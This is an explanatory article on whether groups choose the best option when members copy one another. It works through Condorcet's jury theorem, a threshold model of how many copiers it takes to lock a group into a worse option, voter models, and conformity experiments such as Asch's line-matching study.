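# Can a group settle on the best option when its members copy one another?

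## What the question asks, and how groups do without copying

Collective decision-making is how a group comes to favour one option over others, as when a committee settles on a candidate, an electorate on a policy, or a swarm of bees on a nest site. In almost any such group, some members examine the options themselves and others go by what other members do, which biologists and psychologists call social learning. People tend to trust a majority because many individuals support the same option. If most of them only followed one another, the size of the majority is poor evidence that the option is good.

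In *Dynamical system model predicts when social learners impair collective performance*, Yang, Galesic and colleagues (2021) ask whether a group can still settle on the best option when some members learn from others without weighing the options themselves. Earlier studies disagreed. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, described by Bazazi (2019), people who saw one another's answers did worse as a group and became more confident. Bertrand Jayles and colleagues found in 2017 that social information improved a group's estimates. Others concluded that the result depends on who is connected to whom.

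Yang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how researchers had divided up the problem. The outcome depends jointly on how members decide, how far apart the options are and how strongly people respond to a majority, but few studies had varied these together. Most used tasks with one clearly better option. Other researchers mostly ignored which option was better and studied only which side would win. The 2021 model produces either the good or the bad outcome, depending on whether the share of copiers passes a critical threshold. Yang and Grenier add in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices* that, for factual questions with two possible answers, the outcome also depends on whether people answer in turn or all at once, and on which kind of accuracy the experimenter scores.

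### Evaluators, copiers and three kinds of accuracy

An evaluator, or individual learner, examines the options and chooses on their merits. A copier, or social learner, chooses based on what others have chosen, without examining the options. Most people do some of both, but the division simplifies the arithmetic, and Yang and colleagues got the same main result when they let members fall anywhere between the two.

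An option's merit, written *m*, is the share of people who would choose it after evaluating it fully and alone. They can base the evaluation on facts or on their own moral values. When there are two options and the first has *m* = 0.5, they are equally good. If the first has *m* = 0.6, it is somewhat better than the second.

When a question has a correct answer, accuracy can be measured in three ways. Independent accuracy is the chance that a person judging alone picks the correct option. Individual accuracy is the share of group members who end up with the correct option, averaged over groups. Collective accuracy is the share of groups in which the majority ends up with the correct option.

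Individual accuracy and collective accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose ten committees face the same question, and in each of them 60% of the members get it right when judging alone. Individual accuracy is 60%, and collective accuracy is 100% because all ten majorities are right. The members then confer, and seven committees agree unanimously on the right answer and three on the wrong one. Individual accuracy rises to 70%, while collective accuracy falls to 70%. *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, a summary from the European University Institute (EUI), reports that van de Rijt and Frey observed this pattern in the laboratory. When participants answered in sequence, their individual votes improved on average, but majorities were more often wrong.

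### The benchmark: Galton's ox and Condorcet's theorem

To judge what copying does, we need to know how a group performs without it. In the most famous case, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the cards and ranked the 787 legible guesses. In *Vox Populi* (1907), he reported a median of 1207 lb against a true weight of 1198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets and found small errors in both numbers. The median was 1208 lb, and the ox weighed 1197 lb, exactly the mean of all the guesses. A quarter of the competitors had guessed 1162 lb or less and another quarter 1236 lb or more, so the crowd did far better than most of the people in it.

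The contest involved only one ox, though, and nobody checked whether the competitors had conferred. Galton thought their judgments were "uninfluenced by oratory" but also supposed that some relied on whatever information they could pick up.

For a choice between two options the theory is older. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published his jury theorem in 1785. It has two conditions. The first is competence: each member, judging alone, picks the correct option with the same probability *p*, and *p* is above one half. The second is independence: whether one member is right has no bearing on the chance that another is. For an odd number *n* of members who decide by majority, the probability of a correct decision is

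$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly *k* members are right, and the sum runs over every *k* that makes a majority. Under the two conditions, $P_n$ rises with *n* and approaches 1.

If *p* = 0.6, all three members of a group of three are right with probability 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 21 members the figure is about 83%, and with 101 about 98%. Adding members in pairs shows why larger groups do better. Two newcomers can change the result only when the majority leads by one vote. They correct a wrong majority if both are right, and overturn a right one if both are wrong. The odds of a correction against an overturning are *p* to 1 − *p*, here three to two, so every added pair makes the majority more likely to be right.

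If 100 of the 101 members copy the remaining one, the vote is unanimous but right only 60% of the time, because the copied votes add no evidence to that one person's judgment. Fifty copiers are enough to keep the majority's accuracy at 60%, since they and the person they copy make a majority of 51. If only twenty copy that person and the other eighty judge for themselves, the majority is right about 71% of the time, still well below the 98% when all 101 judge for themselves.

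Copying hurts the group here because everyone copies the same person. If fifty copiers each follow a different one of the 51 evaluators, the majority is right about 93% of the time, exactly as often as the 51 evaluators would be by themselves. When all fifty follow one person, the majority is right 60% of the time, so the number of copiers alone doesn't determine how well a group will do.

### Evaluators who share a source

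Group members' votes can be dependent even when nobody copies. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it does not make the votes statistically independent, because voters are still affected by common causes such as the same witness, the same training or the same hot courtroom. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, say this is arguably true in every courtroom. Jurors all see the same body of evidence, so if it misleads one of them, it is likely to mislead the rest.

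Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, worked out how much sharing a group can stand. Their model offers members two cues. Each member samples the first separately, and it is right with probability $r_L$. The second reaches everyone in identical form, like a landmark the whole herd can see, and is right with probability $r_H$. A member goes by the separate cue with probability *p* (a different quantity from Condorcet's) and otherwise by the shared one, and the majority decides. A very large group is certain to be right only if the members with correct separate information form a majority without help from anyone else, which requires

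$$p > \frac{1}{2 r_L}$$

Below that line, the shared cue determines the group's decision, and the accuracy of a large group falls to $r_H$. With $r_L$ = 0.6, the line is at five sixths, so a very large group is only as accurate as the shared cue once more than one member in six relies on it. The same arithmetic applies to the "opinion leader" of the jury literature, a person whose judgment each of the others copies with some probability, because that judgment acts as a shared cue.

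The table shows, for three cases, the chance that the majority is right. In the last column, each member is still right 60% of the time, but a quarter of them, on average, use a shared cue that is also right 60% of the time.

| Group size | Independent, each right 60% | Independent, each right 40% | Each right 60%, a quarter on a shared cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 64% |
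| 21 | 83% | 17% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 66% |
| Very large | near 100% | near 0% | 60% |

The last column rises and then falls. When the shared cue is right, each member is right with probability 0.70, and a group of 21 reaches a correct majority about 97% of the time. When the cue is wrong, each member is right with probability 0.45, and a group of 21 still reaches a correct majority by chance about a third of the time. Adding more members barely raises the first percentage but lowers the second, which is why Kao and Couzin find that a small group is often the best size.

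Their second model has a single cue whose quality varies for everyone at once, such as a scent in turbulent water. Suppose that each member is right with probability 0.8 half the time, when the cue is good, and with probability 0.4 the other half, when it is bad. A single member is right 60% of the time. A very large group is always right when the cue is good and always wrong when it is bad, so it is right 50% of the time, less often than a single member.

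Kao and Couzin calculate that large groups approach certainty in about a third of possible environments under either model, and in under 8% when both kinds of correlation are present. These figures assume that every combination of parameter values is equally likely, which simplifies the calculation but tells us little about how often animals or voters encounter each one. The mechanism is better supported than the percentages. Yang and colleagues leave the mechanism out of their model, and list as an open question what happens when several evaluators get their information from the same news source.

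### When most people are wrong alone, and what "best" means

The theorem also implies that if each member's independent accuracy is below one half, larger groups do worse. Each added pair of members is then more likely to turn a correct majority wrong than a wrong majority correct. At 40% accuracy, a group of 101 independent evaluators is right about 2% of the time. Yang and Grenier describe such questions as ones whose correct answer is counter-intuitive given what people already believe. Copying can help here. If 100 of the 101 members copy the remaining one, the group is right 40% of the time, which is still poor but about twenty times the rate for independent evaluators.

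Whether every member of a group can be wrong depends on what makes an option best. The best option may be the one that is true, as when a jury decides whether the defendant committed the crime, or the one with the higher payoff, as when a shoal of fish chooses between two food patches and one holds more food. In both cases the answer doesn't depend on what the members think, so all of them can be wrong. An option can also be best on merit, meaning that most people would choose it after fully evaluating the options. If 60% would pick X, then X is better by definition, and a large enough group of independent evaluators will find it. The 40% who prefer Y are not mistaken. So when a study using this standard finds that copying did harm, it means that copying led the group away from what its own members would have wanted.

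It can be unclear what makes an election result correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a presidential vote, where the correct choice might be the candidate who would best promote the public good or the one who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. The same result can be correct by one standard and incorrect by the other. Jury theorems require a standard that does not depend on how the group votes, but many political arguments never specify one.

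### Why people copy at all

People often have good reasons to copy, because evaluating options themselves means giving something up. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (2026), a review, explains that a person who watches others try unfamiliar options learns about them without giving up the best option already known. The review also describes what economists call a free-rider problem. If everyone can use the information that exploration produces, each person has a reason to leave the exploring to someone else, and the group explores too little. Experiments have given mixed results on how far people behave this way.

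In a 2023 evolutionary model from *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning*, copying tended to be more beneficial when individuals had less time to learn for themselves, when there were more options to try and when the options' rewards were hard to tell apart. It was less beneficial when the environment changed too quickly, because what others had learned was then out of date.

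People copy because they think others know more. Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011), in *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*, found in a series of experiments that participants' use of social information depended on their own confidence, the difficulty of the task, the cost of learning alone, and how far the people they could copy agreed. That is roughly what a sensible person would do, yet participants in controlled experiments consistently copy less than would be good for them, according to *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information* (2026). The group may not lose by this, since a person who looks at the options instead of copying can supply a judgment that the others do not already have.

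## How the share of copiers changes the outcome

In the jury example, each copier followed one person and then the vote closed. Members of real groups more often see how many people hold each option. Many of these people are copiers too, and anyone can change their mind later. Yang and colleagues' 2021 model describes this situation with two options, X and Y, and a group so large that chance differences between members average out. X has merit *m*, a share *s* of the members are copiers, and the other 1 − *s* are evaluators.

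### From two kinds of member to one equation

Let *x* be the share of the whole group that holds X at a given moment. Members reconsider from time to time, and *x* grows by the number who switch from Y to X and shrinks by the number who switch back. Yang and colleagues took this bookkeeping from a model of languages competing for speakers, and they apply it to each kind of member separately. If $x_j$ is the share holding X among members of kind *j*, then

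$$\frac{dx_j}{dt} = P_{YX}\,(1-x_j) - P_{XY}\,x_j$$

where $P_{YX}$ is the rate at which members who hold Y switch to X, and $P_{XY}$ is the rate in the other direction.

An evaluator who reconsiders picks X with probability *m*, whatever the rest of the group is doing. So $P_{YX}$ is *m*, $P_{XY}$ is 1 − *m*, and the right-hand side reduces to *m* minus the current share of evaluators who favour X. That share moves towards *m* and stays there.

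A copier who reconsiders picks X with probability *f*(*x*). This is the conformity function, the curve that turns the share of others holding an option into a copier's chance of choosing it. Yang and colleagues assume that the curve is symmetric, so a copier who sees 70% for X is as likely to choose X as a copier who sees 70% for Y is to choose Y. The copiers' share then moves towards *f*(*x*) in the same way that the evaluators' share moves towards *m*. Weighting the two kinds by their numbers gives one equation for the whole group:

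$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (1-s)\,m + s\,f(x) - x$$

The group stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which means that

$$x = (1-s)\,m + s\,f(x)$$

With no copiers, *x* = *m*. If every member is a copier, the equation no longer includes merit, and a group that already agrees on one option stays with it, however bad it is.

### Which resting points last

A solution of this equation is a resting point, but a group stays near it only if small disturbances die out. Suppose a few members switch to X by chance and raise *x* by one percentage point. Each copier's chance of choosing X then rises by about *f*′(*x*) points, where *f*′ is the slope of the conformity function. Copiers are a share *s* of the group, so the disturbance produces about *s* · *f*′(*x*) points of new support. If that is less than one, the disturbance fades and the resting point is stable, but if it is more than one, the disturbance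 grows and the group moves away.

When the options are equally good, an even split is always a resting point. It is stable as long as *s* · *f*′(0.5) is below one, so the critical threshold is

$$s_c = \frac{1}{f'(0.5)}$$

Above that share of copiers, the even split becomes unstable and two stable states appear, one with a majority for X and one with a majority for Y. The group is then bistable, and its starting point and chance determine which majority it reaches. Since *s* cannot exceed one, the formula gives a threshold only if the slope at the midpoint is greater than one, which means that copiers over-respond to a small majority.

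Yang and colleagues proved this for any increasing symmetric curve, but they go slightly too far in concluding that two outcomes are possible only when the slope at the midpoint exceeds one. If copiers toss a coin when the majority is below 70% and always follow it when it is larger, their curve is flat at the midpoint. Yet with 80% copiers and equal options, a 90% majority for either side would still sustain itself, because all the copiers would follow it and half the evaluators would choose the same side. The formula works for curves that are steepest in the middle, but for other curves the slope further out also matters.

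### A worked example

Yang and Grenier use the curve

$$f(x) = \frac{x^\alpha}{x^\alpha + (1-x)^\alpha}$$

The odds that a copier chooses X are the odds of X in the group raised to the power *α*. With *α* = 2, a 60–40 split in favor of X has odds of 1.5 to 1, so the copier's odds are 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance of choosing X. Near a 50–50 split, the copier's chance of choosing X changes *α* times as fast as X's share of the group. For equally good options, the threshold share of copiers is therefore 1/*α*, which is half the group when *α* = 2 and a third when *α* = 3.

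If X is the better option, its merit draws members towards it, so it takes a larger share of copiers for the worse option to hold a majority. For *m* = 0.6 and *α* = 2, the threshold rises to about 0.67. The table shows the percentage of the group that holds the better option at each resting point, for several shares of copiers.

| Copiers | Better outcome | Dividing line (unstable) | Worse outcome |
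|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | none | none |
| 30% | 65% | none | none |
| 50% | 75% | none | none |
| 70% | 86% | 42% | 25% |
| 80% | 91% | 47% | 14% |
| 90% | 96% | 49% | 6% |

When the share of copiers is below the threshold, the evaluators give the better option, X, a lead, and the copiers enlarge it. Above the threshold, the copiers enlarge the lead of whichever option is ahead, even if it is the worse one.

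In the row with 80% copiers, if everyone reconsiders once per round and 60% hold X at the start, X's share rises to 67%, 77%, 85% and 90% over the next four rounds and levels off at 91%. If 40% hold X at the start, its share falls to 37%, 32%, 27% and 21%, and levels off at 14%. In a group of 100, those 14 supporters are twelve of the twenty evaluators and two of the eighty copiers. Most evaluators still prefer X, but they are too few to bring the others back. Another third of the group would have to switch to X at once before copying began to increase its share.

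Failure therefore becomes possible at the threshold, but not necessarily likely. With *m* = 0.6 and 80% copiers, the group fails only if the better option starts with less than about 47% support. If all members judge alone before looking at what others chose, a large group starts near 60% and ends up at the better outcome. Small groups are more likely to start too low by chance. Counting only chance in the opening judgments, about 8% of groups of 21 would start below 47%, compared with about 0.4% of groups of 101.

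A better option that arrives late is at a much greater disadvantage because it starts with no supporters. In a group with 60% copiers, it still climbs to 81% support. With 80% copiers, it stalls at 14%, and the older, worse option is locked in. A large difference in merit does surprisingly little to prevent this. The threshold share of copiers rises only from about 73% at *m* = 0.7 to 81% at *m* = 0.9. Even if every evaluator would choose X, a group with more than 83% copiers can keep a majority for Y.

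These figures depend much less on the particular curve than on the strength of conformity. Yang and colleagues used a different curve in 2021, made of two power curves joined at the midpoint. With the same slope of 2 at the midpoint, the threshold for *m* = 0.6 is 0.70 instead of 0.67, and with 80% copiers the resting points are 16%, 46% and 91%. With *α* = 1.5 in the 2021 curve, the threshold for *m* = 0.6 rises to about 0.81, so a group with 80% copiers would just escape. To apply the threshold to a real group, one has to know how strongly its members follow a majority, which experimenters have measured with varying results.

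### When merit changes

An option's merit, *m*, can change while the group is using it, as when a supplier improves its product or new evidence comes out about a policy. In a group with few copiers, *x* follows *m*. In a bistable group, *x* also depends on its earlier value, which Yang and colleagues call path dependence.

With 80% copiers and *α* = 2 as before, about 6% of the group hold X when it starts as the worse option, with merit *m* = 0.3. As X improves, its share rises to 14% at *m* = 0.6 and 22% at *m* = 0.8, although four evaluators in five now prefer it. The lower resting point disappears only when *m* passes about 0.88, and X's share then jumps from 30% to 98%. If X later gets worse again, it keeps its majority until *m* falls below about 0.12.

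Anywhere between those two values, the majority is better evidence about the group's past than about the options. A sudden swing is also weak evidence that something important has just happened, because the last in a long series of small improvements can set it off. But the width of the range is sensitive to the curve. With the 2021 curve and *α* = 2, the range runs from about 0.22 to 0.78. In the case Yang and colleagues plot, with 80% copiers and *α* = 1.5, it shrinks to roughly 0.42 to 0.58, so only fairly close contests are path dependent.

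### Members who do some of both

Yang and colleagues checked whether their threshold survives when they relax the assumptions. Besides letting members mix evaluating and copying, they placed members on a grid where copiers see only their neighbours, and they added noise. The threshold remained each time. (It does not appear in every later model. In a network version that *Evolutionary dynamics of collective decision-making with local social influence* (2026) describes, social learning lowers the better option's share but never costs it the majority.)

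In one of these checks, Yang and colleagues compared three distributions of members' tendencies to copy, and the skewed one gave very different resting points from the other two. In *Symmetric conformity functions make decision-making processes independent of the distribution*, Jędrzejewski and Hernández (2024) found that this happened because the skewed distribution had a different average. If the conformity function is symmetric, the resting points depend only on the average tendency to evaluate, not on how that tendency is spread across the group.

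Their proof is short. Suppose that a member evaluates with probability *p* and otherwise copies. At rest, the chance that this member holds X is

$$x_p = \frac{p\,m + (1-p)\,f(x)}{p + (1-p)\,[\,f(x) + f(1-x)\,]}$$

The numerator is the rate at which a member holding Y switches to X, and the denominator is that rate plus the rate of switching back. For a symmetric curve, *f*(*x*) and *f*(1 − *x*) add up to one, so the denominator is one for every member. The fraction is then a straight-line function of *p*, so its average depends only on the average of *p*. A group in which 20% of the members always evaluate therefore has the same resting points as one in which everyone evaluates 20% of the time. It also makes no difference whether people keep the same tendency for life or draw a new one for each decision.

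Without symmetry, all this can fail. Take copiers who switch only if three members picked at random all hold the other option, so that *f*(*x*) = *x*³. At an even split, such a copier switches only one time in eight, whichever option the copier holds. Let the two options be equally good and let the average tendency to evaluate be one half. Jędrzejewski and Hernández's equations then give two different answers:

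- If half the members always evaluate and the other half always copy, the threshold is one third copiers. The group is above it, and settles at about 72% for one option or the other.
- If every member evaluates half the time, copying has to make up two thirds of decisions before a majority can sustain itself. The group is below that, and stays evenly split.

The difference comes from how seldom these copiers switch. A member who both copies and evaluates keeps replacing the copied choice with an evaluated one, and near an even split evaluation has much more influence than copying. A permanent copier never evaluates, so nothing counteracts the majority's influence, even if it acts slowly. Jędrzejewski and Hernández suggest testing for this difference by running the same task once with fixed roles and once with roles reassigned at each decision, keeping the average tendency the same. If the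 results differed, the participants' conformity function would probably not be symmetric.

Jędrzejewski and Hernández also let an option's merit depend on its popularity. Electric cars become more practical as charging stations spread, while a bus becomes less pleasant as it fills up. If evaluators' chance of choosing an option falls by one percentage point for every extra point of popularity around an even split, the threshold at *α* = 2 rises from one half copiers to two thirds, because crowding sends evaluators to the other option. If their chance rises by half a point instead, the threshold falls to one third, because evaluators then add to the lead of whichever option is ahead, even though they assess the options as carefully as before.

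### Is proportional copying harmless?

Suppose that copiers choose each option in proportion to its current share, so that *f*(*x*) = *x*. The condition for rest becomes *x* = (1 − *s*)*m* + *s* · *x*, and as long as there are any evaluators, its only solution is *x* = *m*. There is no threshold, because the slope of the curve is one and *s* times the slope is therefore below one.

The threshold also disappears for the curve above when *α* is less than one, so that copiers under-respond to a majority. Whenever the better option has less than half the group, both evaluators and copiers push its share up, so it cannot get stuck there. Copying still shrinks its lead, and with *α* = 0.5, 80% copiers and *m* = 0.6, the group settles at 53%. Yang and colleagues conclude that with proportional or weaker copying, the majority always favours the option with higher merit.

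That conclusion holds for the very large groups that the equation describes. In a small group such as a committee, chance does not average out, and proportional copying increases its effect. Kirman (1993), in *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment*, proposed a model of this kind to explain why ants with two identical food sources crowd onto one and later switch to the other. In the model, ants recruit each other and occasionally change their minds unprompted. Physicists use nearly the same model for voters, called the noisy voter model.

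Here is the model for a committee of *N* members. At each step, one member chosen at random reconsiders. With probability *e* this member evaluates, and picks X with probability *m*. Otherwise the member copies one of the other *N* − 1 members, chosen at random. If *n* members hold X, the chances that *n* goes up or down by one are

$$P(n \to n+1) = \frac{N-n}{N}\left[e\,m + (1-e)\frac{n}{N-1}\right]$$

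$$P(n \to n-1) = \frac{n}{N}\left[e\,(1-m) + (1-e)\frac{N-n}{N-1}\right]$$

Copying does not change the average share of members holding X, because a copier's chance of picking X equals the share of the other members who hold it. Only evaluations move the average, and they move it towards *m*. The share holding X is therefore *m* when averaged over many groups, or over a long time in one group.

To find the spread around that average, we can use the fact that in the long run the group must go from *n* to *n* + 1 as often as from *n* + 1 to *n*. Mori, Hisakado and Nakayama (2018), in *A voter model on networks and multivariate beta distribution*, solve this condition step by step from one value of *n* to the next, and arrive at a beta-binomial distribution:

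$$P(n) = \binom{N}{n}\frac{B(n+a,\;N-n+b)}{B(a,b)}$$

Here *B* is the beta function, a standard integral. In the notation of the committee,

$$a = m\,\frac{e\,(N-1)}{1-e}, \qquad b = (1-m)\,\frac{e\,(N-1)}{1-e}$$

For 100 members who evaluate 20% of the time, with *m* = 0.6, the fraction is 0.2 × 99 / 0.8 = 24.75, so *a* = 14.85 and *b* = 9.9. The better option's average share is 60%, but the standard deviation is about 11 percentage points, compared with 5 for 100 independent evaluators. The worse option has a majority about 17% of the time, and the group is tied another 2%. (The beta distribution that approximates this one for large groups gives 15% for a wrong majority.) Without copying, the worse option would have a majority less than 2% of the time, so proportional copying makes a wrong majority about ten times as likely without changing individual accuracy.

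For all but very small groups, the spread is about the same as in a group of *e* × *N* people who all evaluate independently. The committee of 100 is about as reliable as 21 independent evaluators, whose majority is right 83% of the time. The worse option would lead about 7% of the time if the committee's members evaluated half the time, and about 30% of the time if they evaluated one time in twenty.

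Copying is still better than guessing, because copied choices reflect some of the evaluators' judgment. If the 100 members tossed a coin whenever they did not evaluate, each would choose the better option with probability 0.52, and the worse option would win a majority about 31% of the time.

Proportional copying does less harm in larger groups. With 1,000 members who evaluate 20% of the time, the worse option leads only about 0.2% of the time. In an electorate of millions, proportional copying is close to harmless, provided that everyone can copy anyone and a reasonable share of people evaluate. Yang and colleagues describe a dispute among political scientists, some of whom argue that the choices of uninformed voters cancel out as noise, while others argue that they lead to bad policies. The choices of proportional copiers would cancel out in a large electorate, but those of copiers who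 over-respond to a majority would not, because the threshold does not go away as the group grows.

### Wandering and lock-in

When evaluation is very rare, even proportional copying can produce near-unanimous groups. If the options are equally good and *a* and *b* both equal one, every split is equally likely, as *Mean First Passage Time of the Symmetric Noisy Voter Model* (2025) notes for large groups. When both are below one, the group spends most of its time close to unanimity for one option or the other. A committee of 100 falls below this threshold when fewer than about two decisions in a hundred are evaluations.

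Such a committee works differently from a locked-in group, though the two are easy to confuse from a single observation. Moran, Fosset and colleagues (2020), in *Schrödinger's ants*, stress that no state in Kirman's model is an equilibrium that the group returns to. The group keeps wandering and eventually visits every split. They calculate that the typical time for a switch between the two food sources is 1/(2*ε*), where *ε* is the rate at which a single ant changes its mind spontaneously. If an ant does so once in 100 time units on average, the typical time for the colony to switch is 50 units. The strength of recruitment has no effect on this time. In a group that over-responds to majorities, by contrast, members who leave the majority tend to be drawn back by copying. The group can then leave the worse outcome only through a long run of chance changes against that tendency, and such runs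 become much rarer as the group grows.

The spread that the model predicts can be compared with real votes. Mori and colleagues analyzed the vote shares of 3,105 US counties in the ten presidential elections from 1980 to 2016. After they removed national swings, a county's share still varied around its own long-run average with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. If 10,000 voters decided independently, the standard deviation would be about half a point. By the rule above, about forty independent voters would produce a spread of 8 points, so in a county of 10,000 voters only one decision in 250 would be an evaluation rather than a copy.

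That is hard to believe, and copying is probably only part of the explanation. A factory closure or a popular local candidate can move many voters in a county at once, even if none of them copies anyone. Mori and colleagues match the data reasonably well by letting neighbouring counties influence each other, but they choose the model's settings to reproduce the 8-point spread, so matching it does not test the model. Those settings also leave less than one uninfluenced voter per county and remove the lasting political differences between counties, which Mori and colleagues acknowledge is a problem.

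## How strongly people follow a majority

The critical threshold exists only if copiers over-respond to a majority, and only experiments can show whether people do. Experimenters show participants majorities of different sizes and record the participants' choices. They usually cannot tell who copied and who evaluated the options, so they measure the response of the whole group. By the rule in the last section, a small lead grows only if the slope of this response is above one.

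### Three shapes of curve

Claidière, Bowler and colleagues (2014), in *Frequency of Behavior Witnessed and Conformity in an Everyday Social Context*, distinguish three kinds of conformity. If a person sees that 80% of others hold X, their chance of choosing X is above 80% under hyper-conformity, exactly 80% under linear conformity, and between 50% and 80% under weak conformity. Plotted against the share of others who hold X, this chance forms an S-shaped curve under hyper-conformity, a straight diagonal under linear conformity, and an inverse S, flattest in the middle, under weak conformity. In the last section's formula, an 80% majority gives a 94% chance of choosing X when *α* = 2 and a 67% chance when *α* = 0.5.

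If everyone copies, even a slight S-shape matters. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, a 2024 paper on how migrants adapt to a new culture, uses the same formula and finds that *α* = 1.1 is enough for the more common option to take over completely. A few evaluators would prevent this, because when the options are equally good and *α* = 1.1, the threshold is 91% copiers.

People can produce an S-shaped curve without any wish to agree. If 60% of a population hold X, someone who asks three people at random and does what most of them do will choose X 65% of the time. The slope of the curve at an even split is 1.5. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) covers people who follow the majority of their three contacts with probability *p* and otherwise choose the other option. The slope is then 1.5 × (2*p* − 1), and a lead can last only if this is above 1, which requires *p* to be above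 five sixths. With *p* = 0.9, one option ends up with about 85% of the population, whereas with *p* = 0.8 the population returns to an even split.

Researchers disagree about whether an S-shaped curve in population data is good evidence that people over-respond to a majority. The 2016 paper *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* produced such curves by simulating individuals who copied only the same few demonstrators, or who merely liked one option less. A 2018 reply, *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, found that the effect of preferences disappears under more realistic assumptions and that the effect of fixed demonstrators is weak and easy to control for.

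### Cards at a zoo and lines in a laboratory

At Edinburgh Zoo, Claidière and colleagues measured how the share of people making a choice affected whether others made it too. A research centre there invited visitors to answer questions such as "What do scientists do?" on cards, by writing or drawing. Sixteen earlier cards hung above the desk, and the researchers set the share of written ones at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Over 75 sessions, visitors produced 2,353 cards, of which 1,344 were good enough to analyze. Written cards made up 36% of the new cards when none of the displayed cards were written, and 66% when half were.

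A straight line with a slope of 0.46 accounts for most of the pattern. A slightly S-shaped curve fits better, but its slope never exceeds about 0.7, so the group was well below any threshold. If each session's display came from the cards of the session before, text would settle at about 83%, whatever the first display looked like. *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* describes an earlier round in 2010, in which the curve bent slightly the other way and the predicted resting point was roughly 80%. Claidière and colleagues suspect that neither bend is robust.

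They also argue that a bias for text combined with proportional copying could not have produced their results. That holds if the bias is always towards text. But the same straight line would result if 46% of visitors copied a randomly chosen card and the other 54% followed their own preference, with about three quarters of these preferring to write. The experiment can't distinguish this mixture from a group in which everyone is mildly influenced by the majority. Most of the participants whom observers watched were children, and it mattered little whether they wrote or drew.

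In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, by contrast, the majority was plainly wrong. A participant had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after five to eight actors had all given the same wrong answer. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, notes that participants went along with the actors 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. Conformity therefore falls steeply, by 28 percentage points, when one person in eight dissents. Even the 37% rate is far too low to keep the error going, because if 37% of participants choose the wrong line, the next person sees a majority for the right one. Asch's figure is also on the high side among the 133 conformity studies that Bond and Smith reviewed in 1996.

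Asch's results show that a majority has little influence when the evidence is clear. They are less informative about hard questions, where people have more reason to doubt themselves. Jędrzejewski and Hernández consider it far from clear that any single curve describes how people learn from others.

### Fitting in and being right

Asch attributed conformity to social pressure. The psychologists Deutsch and Gerard pointed out a second possible reason, according to *Conformity in mate choice* (Nöbel, Jacquet and colleagues, 2022). People may follow a majority to fit in or avoid punishment, which is called normative conformity, or because they think its members know something, which is called informational conformity. For example, a tourist who sees everyone in a market eating durian, a foul-smelling fruit, may try it because he infers that it must taste better than it smells.

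Yang and colleagues associate the S-shaped curve with normative conformity, and the linear and inverse-S curves with informational conformity. If they are right, the threshold matters for groups under pressure to agree but not for groups trying to find the best option. They call the link a hypothesis and trace it to a review by Claidiere and Whiten (2012). *Integrating the Study of Conformity and Culture in Humans and Nonhuman Animals* proposed using the two concepts to resolve controversies about conformity in animals.

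People who only want to be right can have good reason to over-respond to a majority, which means choosing its option more often than in proportion to its size. Suppose that 100 people have judged a question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, and that 60 chose X and 40 chose Y. If X and Y were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the odds are now 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300 to 1, in favour of X. Someone using this information to find the right answer should choose X every time, rather than 60% of the time. A weaker response makes sense if many of the 100 were copying one another. The evolutionary models in Nöbel and colleagues' review also explain over-response by its informational benefits.

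The two motives are also hard to separate. Nöbel and colleagues ask, for example, how to classify someone who watches others to learn what will be punished. One way to separate the motives is to let people answer in private, which makes normative conformity less likely, according to the review *Majority rules*. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* had a small sample of people answer both publicly and privately in a task like Asch's. It found both kinds of influence, and the normative kind grew with the size of the majority. Testing the proposed link directly would require measuring the whole curve for the same question, both in public and in private.

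People followed the group more closely when they were rewarded for their own accuracy than when they were rewarded for the group's. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 141 people in 23 groups located places on a map of London by moving a dot that the others could not see. Everyone answered twice, and in half the trials a star showed the group's average position before the second answer. Participants earned entries in a prize draw for their own accuracy in some trials and for the accuracy of the group's average in others.

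When participants' own accuracy counted, the star drew their final answers towards the average, and the group's final average was further from the truth. The probabilities that these effects were real were 99.9% and 99.6%. When the group's accuracy counted, the probabilities were 73% and 69%, which Bazazi and colleagues treat as little evidence of any effect. This contrast alone is not strong evidence that the two conditions differ. Participants had little to gain by fitting in, since nobody could see anyone else's dot. They probably moved towards the average because it seemed a good guess, and in doing so removed some of the variety of answers that had made it a good guess. The experiment does not give a conformity curve, because participants saw an average position instead of the share of people holding an option.

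In some tasks, the right answer is whatever the others choose. Douglas Guilbeault, Spencer Caplan and Charles Yang (not the Yang of the threshold model) studied groups whose members earned small rewards for matching one another, for example by agreeing on a name for an unfamiliar face. Neuroscience News' *Mathematical Rule for How Social Norms Click* reports that people tried different names until they had seen enough agreement on one, and then stuck with it even when they met exceptions. They did not copy the last choice they had seen or always pick the statistically best one.

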